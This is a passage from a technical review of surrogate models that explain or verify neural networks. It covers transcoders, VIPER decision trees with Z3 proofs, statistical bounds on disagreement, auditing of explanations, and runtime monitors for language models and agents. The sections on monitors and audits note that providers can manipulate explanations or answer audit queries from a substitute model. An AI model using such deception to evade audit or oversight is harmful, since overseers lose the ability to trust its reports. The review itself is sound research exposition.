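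The method has weaknesses, and Olah presents it as a preliminary idea. A transcoder could use features with steep slopes that barely activate, which would correct the Jacobian without reproducing the network's computation. A perfect match may also be undesirable. Networks seem to represent more features than they have neurons by spreading each feature over several neurons that also serve other features. If a feature uses ten neurons, Olah expects the Jacobian to have one large component that reflects the feature and nine small ones that are side effects. A transcoder that matched all ten would reproduce the side effects too. The penalty also compares slopes only at the training inputs, so it doesn't directly ensure a match on inputs far from them.

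### Skipping the middle step

Olah points out that imitating a network layer by layer limits how much a transcoder's mechanism can differ from the network's. If two sorting programs had to hold the same contents in memory after every step, they would probably be the same program. A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) weakens this limit, because its features can predict a later layer's output without using the result of the layer in between.

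*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a paper at the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, demonstrates the problem on a hand-built network that computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d). Each input is 1 or −1, and XOR means that the two inputs differ. The first layer has four neurons:

n₁ = ReLU(a − b − 1), n₂ = ReLU(b − a − 1), n₃ = ReLU(c − d − 1), n₄ = ReLU(d − c − 1)

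If a is 1 and b is −1, n₁ is 1. If a and b are equal, n₁ and n₂ are both 0. So n₁ + n₂ is 1 when a and b differ, and n₃ + n₄ does the same for c and d. The second layer combines them:

y = ReLU(n₁ + n₂ + n₃ + n₄ − 1)

This is 1 if both pairs differ and 0 otherwise.

The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder on all 16 possible inputs. With enough pressure towards sparsity, it reproduced both layers' outputs perfectly without ever activating a second-layer feature. Its first-layer features acted as a lookup table and wrote the final answer directly. Four of them each activated for a different one of the four inputs whose answer is true. A single feature can pick out one input in this way. For example, ReLU(a − b + c − d − 3) is 1 for the input (1, −1, 1, −1) and 0 for the other 15. An ordinary per-layer transcoder, which had to predict the second layer's output from that layer's own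 input, kept the middle step.

Comparing outputs on the 16 inputs can't reveal the difference, but other tests can. One test uses the input (1, −1, 1, −1) and sets n₁ to 0 before it reaches the second layer. The network's y falls from 1 to 0, while the lookup table's y stays at 1 because it doesn't depend on n₁. Another test uses an input outside the 16. With a = 2, b = −1 and c = d = 1, the network outputs 1, while a lookup table made of four features like the one above outputs 0.

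### Why the penalty rewards a shortcut

The sparsity penalty that Ameisen and colleagues use adds up this quantity over all the features:

λ · tanh( s · ‖w‖ · u )

Here u is the feature's activity, s is a constant, and w is a single list of the feature's output weights for every layer it writes to. Suppose that writing to one layer requires weights of length 1. One feature that writes to two layers then has a combined length of √2, or about 1.41, whereas two features that write to one layer each have a total length of 2. For 16 layers, the figures are 4 and 16. The tanh function levels off for large values, so extra layers add even less to the penalty. Some CLTs instead limit the number of active features, in which case writing to an extra layer is not penalized at all.

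So once an early feature is active, using it to write later results directly adds less to the penalty than activating the later features that would represent the real steps. A possible fix is to penalise the weights for each layer separately, which would remove this advantage. In an informal trial on Qwen 3 models, this made little difference to how active features were distributed across layers.

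### The evidence from GPT-2 and Gemma 2

The same researchers looked for signs of this shortcut in real language models. In GPT-2 Small, a CLT often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while per-layer transcoders trained under otherwise matching conditions had roughly equal numbers in every layer. In Gemma 2 2B, nearly all the contributions in the CLT's graphs came from the first two layers, while those in the per-layer transcoders' graphs built up steadily across the network.

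The shortcut would produce both patterns, but a CLT that worked as intended would also shift activity towards early layers. It is meant to represent repeated information once, where it first appears, instead of again at every layer.

One example is the MIT License, a standard text that Gemma 2 2B completes from memory. After "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", the next word is "sell". The per-layer transcoders had features for lists of present-tense verbs, which also activated on 11 of 20 newly written lists and on none of 20 control texts. Reversing these features changed the network's prediction in the licence from "sell" to "selling". In an invented licence, it shifted predictions from present-tense verbs to forms such as "publishing" and "printing". The CLT's graph contained no counterpart to these features and suggested that the network had simply memorised the text.

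This is fairly good evidence that the CLT missed something the network uses, because the researchers observed the effect in the network itself. It doesn't show how often the CLT misses such things. The CLT and the per-layer transcoders came from different developers, so differences in training could explain some of the disagreement. The paper calls its evidence from language models preliminary.

Ameisen and colleagues had already noticed a similar case. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", per-layer transcoders showed Copenhagen features activating a Denmark feature, and then the Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other over several layers. The simpler graph from the cross-layer transcoder (CLT) did not show this exchange. Whether that makes the CLT unfaithful depends on whether the exchange also happens in the network, and comparing two surrogates can't establish that.

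### Imitating only what training changed

Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, use a surrogate with an easier task. They start with a seven-billion-parameter base model and a version trained further to reason at length. The surrogate keeps the base model's MLPs and adds a small transcoder, the adapter, beside each one to supply only the difference made by the further training. All other parts, including attention, come from the reasoning model.

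They compared the models' top choices on five million tokens of the reasoning model's own text:

| Model | Top token differs from the reasoning model's |
|---|---|
| Base model | 39.2% |
| Base MLPs with the reasoning model's other parts | 28.5% |
| The same, plus adapters with 0.1 active features per layer | 13.6% |
| The same, plus adapters with 10 active features per layer | 9.2% |
| Base MLPs retrained to imitate the reasoning model | 8.5% |

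The last row shows roughly how much error remains without any sparsity limit. The denser adapters closed almost the whole gap between 28.5% and 8.5%, and the sparsest closed about three quarters of it.

Hu and colleagues measured the error between the surrogate's internal states and the reasoning model's. It was lower than for either unmodified model in the table's first two rows. They also built mixtures that used adapter layers for only the first few layers, the last few, or a single layer. Every mixture was closer to the reasoning model than the full replacement was. If later adapter layers had been compensating for the mistakes of earlier ones, some mixtures should have done worse than the full replacement.

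This result partly reflects the training. Hu and colleagues used a "bridging" loss, which passes one model's internal state through the other model's remaining layers and penalises any change in the output. This is equivalent to testing a mixture with the first or last few layers replaced, so only the single-layer test goes beyond what the adapters were trained to do. Without the bridging loss, the internal states still looked accurate, but the mixtures did much worse. A small error in the internal state can change the output a lot if later layers are sensitive to it.

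The strongest test involved the reasoning model itself. The adapters had about 5,600 features linked to hesitation words such as "wait". Removing these features from the replacement model cut the length of its answers by more than half. Suppressing them in the original reasoning model also shortened its answers, with only a slight loss of accuracy. The surrogate correctly predicted the effect of changing the network, but it explains only what the further training added, not how the base model's MLPs work.

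### Transcoders compared with the network's own neurons

If a transcoder doesn't follow the network's steps, a simpler surrogate may do better. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, keep the most active neurons in each MLP and set the rest to zero. They measure faithfulness by Jacobian alignment, the cosine similarity between the surrogate's table of slopes and the MLP's. The alignment is 1 if the tables are proportional and 0 if they are orthogonal.

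A transcoder for one late layer of Gemma 3 4B scored only about 0.3. Many of its features were near copies of single neurons, reading and writing in almost the same directions. These features alone also scored about 0.3, while the rest together scored about 0.05. In the network's late layers, the pruned neurons matched or beat the full transcoder.

The other features were also less stable. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting values. When each transcoder had a million features, the two in a pair shared only about 22,000, and nearly half of those were copies of neurons. In one type of transcoder, many of the remaining features had hardly changed from their starting values. A feature that depends on the starting values is unlikely to correspond to a definite part of the network.

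Whether transcoders or pruned neurons rank higher depends on the measure. Transcoders reconstructed the MLP's output more accurately, but after a simple learned correction, pruned neurons gave next-token probabilities closer to the original network's. Some of what transcoders reconstruct therefore seems to have little effect on what the network does next. Transcoders were also better at picking out specific two-word phrases, which single neurons almost never did.

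Jacobian alignment favours pruned neurons because their slopes are part of the MLP's Jacobian. It also compares only the effects of small changes to ordinary inputs. If Olah is right that some of the slopes are side effects, a good transcoder should score below 1, though nobody knows how far below. A score of 0.05 for most of the features is still hard to explain as noise.

Shabalin and Piotrowski also examined two CLTs. The more a feature wrote to later layers, the less it resembled any neuron, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93. This fits the Boolean case, but a feature that correctly combined the computations of several layers wouldn't resemble a single neuron either.

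### Is faithfulness more than correct prediction?

These tests assume that the mechanism matters in its own right, which some researchers dispute. They think an unfaithful surrogate is a problem only if it leads people to expect the wrong behaviour on new inputs. They argue that a difference that never affects any output can do no harm, and that anyone who calls a surrogate unfaithful should be able to produce an input on which it fails. People can check whether a surrogate meets this standard without first agreeing on what counts as a mechanism.

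Jacob Drori (2026) gives an example of such a failure in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*. The task was to choose "him" or "her" in sentences about two people, where the pronoun refers to the first person named. Drori searched for a circuit, a small part of a network, that could do this alone, using only sentences in which the two people had different genders. The search ran 100 times from different random starts, and 77 runs found a circuit that did well on those sentences. The circuits looked readable, but when both people had the same gender, many of them gave the right pronoun almost no probability, while the full network gave it an average of 0.81. Those circuits had apparently learned to pick the opposite of the second person's gender. Testing on a new kind of sentence revealed the failure, much as testing on new bracket patterns did for the simplified models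 of Friedman and colleagues.

Georg Lange, who worked on the Boolean case, considers faithfulness a stronger requirement than prediction. Two models could multiply any two numbers correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in school. They would agree on every input, but an explanation of how one works would be wrong for the other. For Lange, a CLT is meant to show how the network solved the task, and perfect reconstruction doesn't achieve that.

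Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that an explanation drawn from a replacement model is first of all an explanation of the replacement. They regard intervention on the original model as the best standard available. For example, Anthropic researchers asked a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas and found a "Texas" feature in its graph. When they replaced it with a "California" feature, the original model answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin". This was a real test because the original model could have answered differently, although the features still came from the transcoder.

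The two sides disagree less than they seem to if "prediction" includes predicting the effects of changes to the network. When people retrain a network or suppress its features, a surrogate with the wrong mechanism can mispredict the result, even if it agreed with the original network on every input. For example, disabling the part of a network that carries digits would break it if it multiplies by the school method, but might not if it multiplies by repeated addition. Setting n₁ to 0 in the Boolean network has the same kind of effect.

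Evidence that g follows the same steps as f is also a reason to expect them to agree on untried inputs, but only as far as the interventions have tested those steps. Drori expects attribution graphs to be more faithful than the pruned circuits, because their builders don't select features directly for task performance, and suggests looking for unseen prompts on which the graphs predict the wrong behaviour.

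## What can be proved or audited about agreement

A short probability argument can bound how often a surrogate and its network will disagree, if testers know how their test inputs relate to the inputs the network will receive in use. Tests of mechanism can't measure this rate. Researchers can also prove some properties of simple surrogates, but they need a further argument to extend those proofs to the network.

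### What a clean test shows

Suppose that g and f disagree on a share ε of inputs. If a tester draws n inputs independently, the chance of seeing no disagreement is

(1 − ε)ⁿ ≤ e^(−εn)

If the true disagreement rate ε is 3/n, the chance of seeing no disagreement in n independent random tests is at most e⁻³, or about 5%. A tester who sees none can therefore be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/n. For 3,000 tests, that limit is 0.1%. A single disagreement in those tests would raise the limit to about 0.16%. Lowering it to one in a million would take about three million tests with no disagreement.

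The calculation assumes that engineers fix the surrogate before testing it. If they test, refit and test again until a version passes, that version may have passed by luck. da Silva and Yovine (2026), in *Learning of Tree Automata applied to Neural Language Acceptors*, allow for this by making each round of testing longer than the last. In round i, they use

n(i) = (1/ε) · ( ln(1/δ) + i · ln 2 )

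tests, where δ is the accepted risk of ever passing a surrogate whose disagreement rate is above ε. The risk allowed is δ/2 in the first round, δ/4 in the second and so on, so the total never exceeds δ. With ε at 0.1% and δ at 5%, the first round takes about 3,700 tests and the tenth about 9,900.

### What happens when the inputs change

All of this applies only to the distribution that supplied the tests. Let P(x) be the probability of input x in testing and Q(x) its probability in deployment. If deployment makes no input more than M times as common, then Q(x) ≤ M · P(x) for every x, and

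Σ Q(x) ≤ M · Σ P(x), summed over the inputs on which g and f disagree

The left side is the disagreement rate in deployment, so that rate is at most M times the rate in testing. If M is 10, a rate of 0.1% in testing guarantees at most 1% in deployment. If M is 1,000, the same testing rate gives a limit of 100%, which guarantees nothing. Guaranteeing at most 1% would then require a testing rate of 0.001%, which would take about 300,000 tests with no disagreements to establish.

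The earlier limit for dangerous inputs is a special case. If one test input in a thousand is dangerous, and only the dangerous ones occur in deployment, in the same proportions relative to each other, each becomes 1,000 times as common as in testing.

For text, M can be enormous. If a new source makes each token in a 50-token passage 1.2 times as likely, the whole passage becomes about 9,100 times as likely. If deployment includes one input that the tests could not have produced, no value of M is large enough. As with ROPE's permitted shifts, someone has to choose M in advance, and an attacker need not stay within that limit.

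The bound is often pessimistic, because the models may agree on the inputs that become more common. A tester can't rely on that without knowing where the models disagree.

### From disagreements to violations

People often care less about disagreement than about whether the network breaks a rule, such as never approving a payment above a certain limit. If f breaks the rule on some input, then either g gives the same output and breaks it too, or g gives a different output. Therefore

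P( f breaks the rule ) ≤ P( g breaks the rule ) + P( g(x) ≠ f(x) )

All three probabilities must refer to the same distribution. If someone proves that g never breaks the rule, and f and g agree on all 3,000 test inputs, then we can say with 95% confidence that f breaks the rule on less than about 0.1% of inputs.

However, the tester could have reached the same conclusion without a surrogate, by checking the network's 3,000 outputs against the rule. The proof about g is more useful when acting on the network's outputs would be dangerous or expensive. Testers can then act on g's outputs and only record the network's outputs for the same inputs.

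Pereira, Nascimento and colleagues (2023), in *Distill n' Explain*, prove a similar bound for explanations. They study graph neural networks, which make predictions about the nodes of a graph, such as papers linked by citations. They distil the network into a linear surrogate and use it to find the nodes that matter most for a prediction. An explanation is unfaithful to the extent that the prediction changes when the nodes are weighted by their importance. The bound is

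unfaithfulness to f ≤ (bound on unfaithfulness to g) + 2α

where α is the largest distillation error. It counts twice because g stands in for f both before and after the weighting. For the bound to hold, α has to cover the reweighted graphs as well as the original one, although the surrogate was fitted only to the original.

### VIPER

Control is a natural place to use a verifiable surrogate, because a controller's mistakes can do physical damage. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) introduced VIPER, which takes a neural network controller trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards), distils it into a decision tree, and then proves properties of the tree.

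To cover the situations that a tree's mistakes lead to, VIPER collects data from the tree's own runs:

1. Let the network control the system, and record each state with the action the network chose.
2. Fit a tree to these records.
3. Let the tree take control, and record the states it reaches. Label each one with the action that the network would have chosen there.
4. Add the new records to the old ones, fit another tree and repeat. At the end, keep the tree that performs best.

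When fitting each tree, VIPER samples a state more often if a mistake there would be costly. The weight of state s is

V(s) − min over a of Q(s, a)

V(s) is the total reward the network can expect from state s onwards. Q(s, a) is the total reward expected if the controller takes action a in that state and the network then takes over. The weight is zero if every action leads to the same reward, and 20 if the worst action would lose 20 points.

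These weights keep the tree from using splits on decisions that hardly matter. On the video game Pong, VIPER reached a perfect score with a tree of 769 nodes. DAGGER, an earlier method that follows the same steps without the weights, needed 7,967 nodes.

### The Pong and cart-pole proofs

Bastani and colleagues couldn't prove that their tree never loses at the real Pong, because they had no mathematical description of how the game works. They wrote a simpler version in which a ball bounces off the walls and ceiling, and the player moves a paddle along the bottom. Five numbers describe the state: the ball's position and velocity in two dimensions, and the paddle's position. VIPER produced a 31-node tree that played perfectly in 50 test games.

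The proof works by induction. If every ball that starts in the upper half of the screen returns there within 40 steps, the tree never loses, because the same argument applies after each return. Both the game and the tree follow linear rules within each region of the state space, so Bastani and colleagues could write the 40-step condition as a set of linear inequalities. They used Z3, an automated solver, to search for a starting state that violates it.

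Z3 found that when the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle moved back and forth and could miss it. Adding a test at the top of the tree that chose a safer action in that region fixed this. So did lengthening the paddle from eight units to nine, though that changes the game instead of the controller. After either fix, Z3 proved in under five seconds that the tree never loses. The proof assumes a game without friction in which the ball always has a certain minimum vertical speed.

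In the cart-pole task, a controller pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced on it. A tree with one test and two leaves kept the pole up for all 200 steps of the test runs. The solver Z3 proved in 1.5 seconds that the tree keeps the pole up, but the proof covers only the first ten steps from starting positions close to upright, and it uses a linear approximation of the physics.

The researchers also wanted to prove that the controller would bring the pole to rest upright. They found that neither the network nor its tree did this, even though both had perfect scores. They proved it only for a new tree, which they fitted not to a neural network but to a conventional controller designed with a model of the physics.

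Proofs of this kind are much easier for trees than for networks. In the real Pong game, Bastani and colleagues calculated how much the state could change before the tree chose a different action. This took less than three seconds for each of five states. For a network with the same inputs, Reluplex, a tool for verifying neural networks, took between 12 and 649 seconds on four of those states and had not finished the fifth after an hour.

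### Why the proofs stop at the tree

In the simplified Pong game, verification found a position from which the tree loses but the original network does not. Bastani and colleagues point out that they had no way of knowing whether the network had other losing positions. The final proof can't rule out faults that only the network has.

The rule-breaking bound could connect the tree's losses to the network's. In a game without randomness, the tree and the network play identically from the same starting position until they first choose different actions. The share of starting positions from which the network loses is therefore at most the share from which the tree loses, plus the share of the tree's games in which the network would have disagreed at least once.

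For long games, this requires extremely high agreement. In *MoËT*, Vasic, Petrovic and colleagues (2019) found that VIPER's best cart-pole tree chose the same action as their network 97% of the time. At that rate, the tree and the network would differ on about six steps in a 200-step game. If these differences were independent, the two would agree on every step in only about one game in 400, so we could learn almost nothing about the network from the bound.

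### Equal rewards from different behaviour

The tree's perfect score on cart-pole doesn't show that it agrees with the network either, because many different controllers can earn the same reward. Vasic and colleagues' own surrogates also scored the maximum of 200 but agreed with the network more than 99% of the time.

Bastani and colleagues construct an extreme case, a corridor with a reward near each end. The network moves left and then steps down to collect the larger reward. A surrogate that always moves left agrees with the network everywhere except at the final step down, but collects no reward. A surrogate that always moves right disagrees with the network at almost every step, but collects nearly as large a reward.

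Similar gaps appear in experiments. In *Neural-to-Tree Policy Distillation with Policy Improvement Criterion*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2021) compared trees with at most 80 nodes on Pong. Their method and VIPER earned similar rewards, but their tree visited states much closer to the network's (a distance of 0.09, compared with 0.34 for VIPER). A version of VIPER that collected data only from the network's games was about as faithful as their tree but scored −7.6 instead of 21.

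Liu, Chen and Tan (2023), in *Fidelity-Induced Interpretable Policy Extraction for Reinforcement Learning*, tested surrogates on a harder task from the strategy game StarCraft II, in which the controller commands eight soldiers. Their method adds a penalty for disagreeing with the network, and they used it to fit trees and two other kinds of model:

| Surrogate | Decisions that match the network's | Games won |
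|---|---|---|
| VIPER tree | 76.5% | 0.7% |
| DAGGER tree | 76.7% | 22.8% |
| Liu and colleagues' tree | 79.1% | 24.0% |
| Liu and colleagues' nearest-neighbour model | 77.4% | 64.3% |
| Liu and colleagues' support vector machine | 76.9% | 78.8% |

The agreement rates are within three percentage points of each other, but the share of games won ranges from almost none to more than three quarters. Which decisions a surrogate gets wrong evidently matters more here than how many it gets wrong. VIPER's weighting is meant to address this problem, but Liu and colleagues suggest that the weighting discarded too many useful examples on this task.

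### Putting the tree in control

If engineers deploy the tree instead of the network, the proof covers the controller that makes the decisions, regardless of how closely the tree matches the network.

Replacing the network with a surrogate can reduce performance. On a simulated running robot called half-cheetah, VIPER's tree scored 4,014 points and the network 4,189. The tree also needed 9,757 nodes, far too many for anyone to read. On the StarCraft task, no tree won a quarter of its games. Sometimes, though, the surrogate scores higher than the network. On a simulated moon landing, Vasic and colleagues' best surrogate scored over 260 and the network 191, although they picked that surrogate from many candidates.

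Size also affects how long verification takes. In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, the tree for each agent has about 1,800 leaves at a depth of 15 and 4,200 at a depth of 20. Trees grow large partly because an ordinary tree tests one feature at a time, so it has to approximate a diagonal boundary with a staircase. Vasic and colleagues use a linear rule to choose between several small trees. On cart-pole, their surrogate reduced to a single weighted sum of the four state variables. The same ten-step proof took 5.5 to 11.7 seconds for models with two trees and up to 336 seconds with eight.

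Deploying the tree still leaves some assumptions unproved. The network that played the real Pong read images from the screen, while its tree read seven numbers describing the ball and paddle. Another program has to extract those numbers, and a proof about the tree does not cover that program's mistakes. The model of the environment can also be wrong. For example, the cart-pole proof uses linear physics, which is wrong for large angles.

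Later work tries to repair trees automatically when a proof fails. *VESPA* (2026) calculates how many steps a tree is safe for and which regions lead to failure at which step, then uses this to adapt the tree. An alternative is a shield, a separate program that overrides the network's unsafe actions. A shield preserves more of the network's performance, but *VESPA* notes that it must itself be provably safe and must stay in place as long as the network is in use.

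### Auditing explanations from outside

The tests so far assume that someone can run the network on any input, but an outside auditor may not be able to. A company that screens job applicants, for example, might disclose its decisions and an explanation for each one but keep the model secret. Providers can manipulate explanations, so an auditor would want to check that they match the model. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) ask how many cases that check would require.

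They treat each explanation as a local surrogate, g_x, with a stated region R_x around the input x. The local loss is the share of real inputs in the region on which the two differ:

L(x) = P( g_x(x′) ≠ f(x′), given that x′ lies in R_x )

The auditor chooses a threshold γ, such as 10%, and wants to know what share of explanations have a local loss of at least γ. The difficulty depends on the locality λ. Each explanation covers a region of inputs, and λ is the probability that a random input falls in the least likely of these regions. If λ is one in a million, an auditor with 10,000 cases will usually have no other case in that region to check the explanation against.

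Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove a lower and an upper bound on the number of cases. Both allow the auditor a small error ε₁ in the threshold, as a proportion of γ, and a small error ε₂ in the estimated share. For the lower bound, let ε be the larger of these. Whatever method the auditor uses, there is some classifier with explanations of locality λ for which the estimate is wrong at least a third of the time, if the number of cases is no more than

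c₀ / ( ε · λ^(1 − c₁ε) )

where c₀ and c₁ are constants. The proof constructs classifiers that nobody can tell apart without seeing several cases in the same region.

For the upper bound, the auditor splits the cases into two halves and uses one half to check the explanations in the other. Apart from logarithmic factors, the number of cases that suffices is of the order of

1/ε₂² + 1/( λ · γ² · ε₁² )

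When the permitted errors are small, both bounds grow roughly in proportion to 1/λ. With γ and ε₁ both at 10%, the second term is one million when λ is 1% and ten billion when λ is one in a million. The lower bound is for the worst case, so a particular company's explanations may be easier to audit.

Accurate explanations often need tiny regions. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg give an example in which the data lie on three concentric spheres in d dimensions, and f labels the middle sphere differently from the other two. Any linear explanation that covers a ball around a point on the outer sphere either is wrong on at least a sixth of the inputs in its region or has a region that contains at most a share 3^(1−d) of all inputs. In 20 dimensions, that share is less than one in a billion.

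An explanation that passes such an audit could still mislead people, as in the earlier example of a hidden reliance on race. But if an audit can't even establish a match, users have no reason to believe the explanation.

### What more access would change

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg suggest that auditors with more access to the model might overcome this problem, but they leave open what kind of access would be enough. The simplest kind is permission to run the model on chosen inputs, which lets the auditor create inputs inside a region instead of waiting for them to appear. If 300 of these inputs show no disagreement, the local loss is below about 1% with 95% confidence, however small the region is.

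This works only if the created inputs resemble the real ones in that region. For images, it is unclear what resemblance would mean, since few real photographs look like LIME's variants.

An auditor who can choose the inputs can also check whether a model's decisions depend on a particular feature, such as an applicant's sex. *XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) studies this problem. Without explanations, the auditor can test random pairs of inputs that differ only in that feature. If the decision changes in a share ε of all such pairs, finding one of them takes on the order of 1/ε tests.

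Suppose instead that the model is linear and the provider answers each query with the nearest input that would get the opposite decision. The line between the two inputs points in the direction of the model's weights, so one query is enough to check whether the model uses the sensitive feature. If both inputs have the same value for that feature, its weight is zero. For a decision tree, the provider can reveal the path behind each decision. On a set of credit data, finding the sensitive feature in a tree with 1,030 nodes took 54 queries on average with these paths and 905 random tests without them.

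These savings depend on the auditor knowing what kind of model is being audited and on the provider answering truthfully. Yadav and colleagues note that if the provider answers every query from a model other than the real one, the auditor can't detect the switch from the answers. They suggest having a trusted third party hold the real model and answer the queries. If only the explanations might be false, checking them can take more queries than testing pairs at random, so an auditor who distrusts the provider may do better to ignore the explanations.

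### Searching for disagreements

Random testing is a slow way to find rare disagreements. Auditors who can run the network as often as they like can search for them instead, as Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017) do in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*. Their networks accept or reject strings of symbols, and the surrogate is a finite automaton meant to do the same.

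The method is based on L*, an algorithm from 1987 that learns an automaton from two kinds of query. A membership query checks whether the network accepts a given string, which takes one run of the network. An equivalence query checks whether the current automaton matches the network on every string and, if not, returns a counterexample. *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples (2024)* applies the approach to transformers and notes that equivalence queries are generally intractable.

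Weiss and colleagues approximate the answer with a second automaton, which they build by grouping similar internal states of the network. They then look for a string on which this automaton and the surrogate differ. At least one must be wrong, so they run the network on the string to find out which. If the surrogate is wrong, L* uses the string to correct it. If the second automaton is wrong, they divide its groups more finely and continue. Because they check each string against the network, every counterexample L* receives is a real disagreement between the network and the surrogate.

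They compared this search with random sampling on a network trained to recognise balanced brackets among other letters. In 400 seconds, the search produced an automaton that handled eight levels of nesting and agreed with the network on 99.98% of its training strings. Random sampling produced one that handled only two levels and agreed on 87%. The search also found an unbalanced string that the network wrongly accepted, although the network had classified all of its roughly 44,600 training strings correctly.

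Another network had learned to recognise simple email addresses and made no mistakes on 40,000 training strings or 2,000 test strings. Within seconds, the search found that the network accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. Random sampling found no new counterexample in 400 seconds. The test result implied that the error rate was probably below about 0.15% on strings like the test strings, but it gave no assurance about other strings.

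### What a failed search shows

One confirmed counterexample proves that the surrogate and the network are not equivalent, but it doesn't show how often they differ. A search that finds no counterexample doesn't prove that they are equivalent. Weiss and colleagues point out that their two automata can agree with each other while both differ from the network, for example because the groups of internal states are too coarse. In one of 54 experiments on randomly generated languages, the search stopped at a two-state automaton that matched the network poorly. In 36 of them, it recovered exactly the language that the network had been trained on.

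A search can also miss disagreements by leaving out the inputs where they occur. An earlier method for learning grammars with nested brackets assumes that the network rejects every string with mismatched brackets, so it never tests those strings. Da Silva and Yovine applied it to a transformer trained on balanced brackets, and it produced the correct two-rule grammar. When they also allowed queries about strings with mismatched brackets, the transformer accepted the string in 9,535 of 12,001 such queries. The grammar rejects all of these strings, so it was badly wrong about how the transformer treats them, although it matched the transformer perfectly on well-formed strings.

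The learner chose its questions based on earlier answers, so the share of accepted strings isn't an error rate for any realistic source of text. For the same reason, da Silva and Yovine warn that finding no such string would have been weaker evidence than finding one. Putting a limit on the error rate would require a separate random sample of malformed strings.

Testers can check how well a search finds disagreements by planting some. They alter the surrogate on a few kinds of input, run the search without information about where the changes are, and count how many it finds. If it finds 19 out of 20, its failure to find any other disagreements is stronger evidence of agreement than if it finds two. But the planted disagreements may be easier to find than the real ones, especially if an attacker is looking for inputs the testers never thought of.

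## Trials of surrogates as runtime monitors

A runtime monitor has to work while the network is in use, on inputs that nobody has checked, whereas audits and searches look for disagreements before anyone relies on the surrogate. Researchers have tried using surrogates as monitors, choosing either hidden Markov models (HMMs) or Markov chains, which are like HMMs with visible states. Some monitors take their states from the numbers inside a language model. Others watch an agent, an AI system that carries out a task in several steps, and take their states from facts about its situation, such as whether a stove is on.

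### Chains over a language model's internal states

A language model's internal state is too detailed for anyone to count its transitions directly. Llama-7B, an open model from 2023, produces 131,072 numbers for every token, 4,096 in each of its 32 layers. *LUNA* (Song, Xie and colleagues, 2023) compresses these numbers and divides the result into regions, using either a regular grid or clusters of similar states. Each region becomes a state of the chain, and the transition probabilities are calculated by counting moves between regions. Some versions instead fit an HMM to the sequence of regions.

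To detect false answers, the researchers give each region the average truthfulness of the training answers that passed through it. They score a new answer by averaging these values over the regions it passes through. To detect unusual inputs, they average the transition probabilities, because a text unlike the training data should produce rarer transitions. In one example, an ordinary sentence scored 0.78 and one in a Shakespearean style scored 0.34.

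Song and colleagues tested, for each of 180 combinations of settings, whether the transition probabilities differed significantly between normal and abnormal cases. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, only 20% of the combinations passed for one model, compared with 64% on a set of programming problems. About 5% would pass by chance, so the chains contain some information, but finding good settings for a task requires labelled examples of the failure.

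Researchers usually score these detectors by AUC, the chance that a detector rates a random abnormal case as more suspicious than a random normal one. Guessing scores 0.5. LUNA's best AUC for detecting adversarial attacks was 0.83, but this was the highest score from many settings, so the same setting would likely score lower on fresh data.

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Polling Hallucinations in Large Language Models via State Transition Dynamics*, used similar chains to detect hallucinations, which are fluent but false statements. Their system, PoLLMgraph, divides internal states into 250 clusters by default. One version fits separate Markov chains to true and false answers and uses Bayes' rule to decide which chain better explains a new answer. Another fits an HMM with 100 hidden states and counts how often each one occurs in true and false answers. These are the AUC scores on models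 with 13 billion parameters:

| Fitted on | Tested on | Markov chain | HMM | Best earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | TruthfulQA | 0.64–0.73 | 0.83–0.88 | 0.67 |
| HaluEval | HaluEval | 0.62–0.69 | 0.71–0.75 | 0.67 |
| HaluEval | TruthfulQA | 0.64–0.72 | 0.74–0.77 | 0.63 |
| Some TruthfulQA topics | Other TruthfulQA categories | – | 0.66–0.75 | – |

The HMM lost much of its advantage on unfamiliar questions but still did better than guessing. Zhu and colleagues credit the order in which the model moves between internal states. However, they simplify the HMM's formula when scoring an answer:

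p(clusters visited | label) ≈ Π Σ p(s | label) · p(o_t | s)

Here o_t is the cluster at step t, the sum is over the hidden states s, and the product is over the steps. Shuffling the steps would not change this score, so their order can matter only when fitting the HMM. The Markov chain does use order when scoring, but it did worse.

Another language model supplied the true-or-false labels, so the AUC partly measures agreement with that model. PoLLMgraph wrongly flagged true answers about watermelon seeds and Napoleon's height, perhaps because the word combinations were unusual. It also failed to flag a false claim that scientists are hiding parallel universes.

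A detector with a good AUC can still raise mostly false alarms if failures are rare. If the scores for true and false answers follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUC of 0.85 can catch 77% of false answers while flagging 23% of true ones. If one answer in 1,000 were false, about one alarm in 300 would be correct.

The models in both studies date from 2023 or earlier, and a chain fitted to one model's internal states can't simply be applied to another model. Zhu and colleagues warn that training the same model further may also change what its states mean. A high AUC shows that the regions a model visits are related to whether its answer is true. It doesn't measure fidelity, because it doesn't show that the chain moves between regions as the model does.

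### How ProbGuard estimates the chance of staying safe

*ProbGuard* (Wang and Wei, 2025) builds a chain from facts that people choose. In its example, a household robot is boiling water when someone asks it to fetch a package from the porch. The safety rule is that the robot must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. Leaving doesn't break the rule, but a monitor that reacts only after the rule is broken would react too late. ProbGuard works in five steps.

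1. Choose yes-or-no facts, called predicates. Here they are whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen, and whether it has been away for at least ten minutes. Each possible combination is a state, and the experts mark the unsafe ones.
2. Record runs of the agent and count its moves between states. In the example, the robot went from "stove off, in the kitchen" to "stove on" in 31 of 184 cases, or about 17%.
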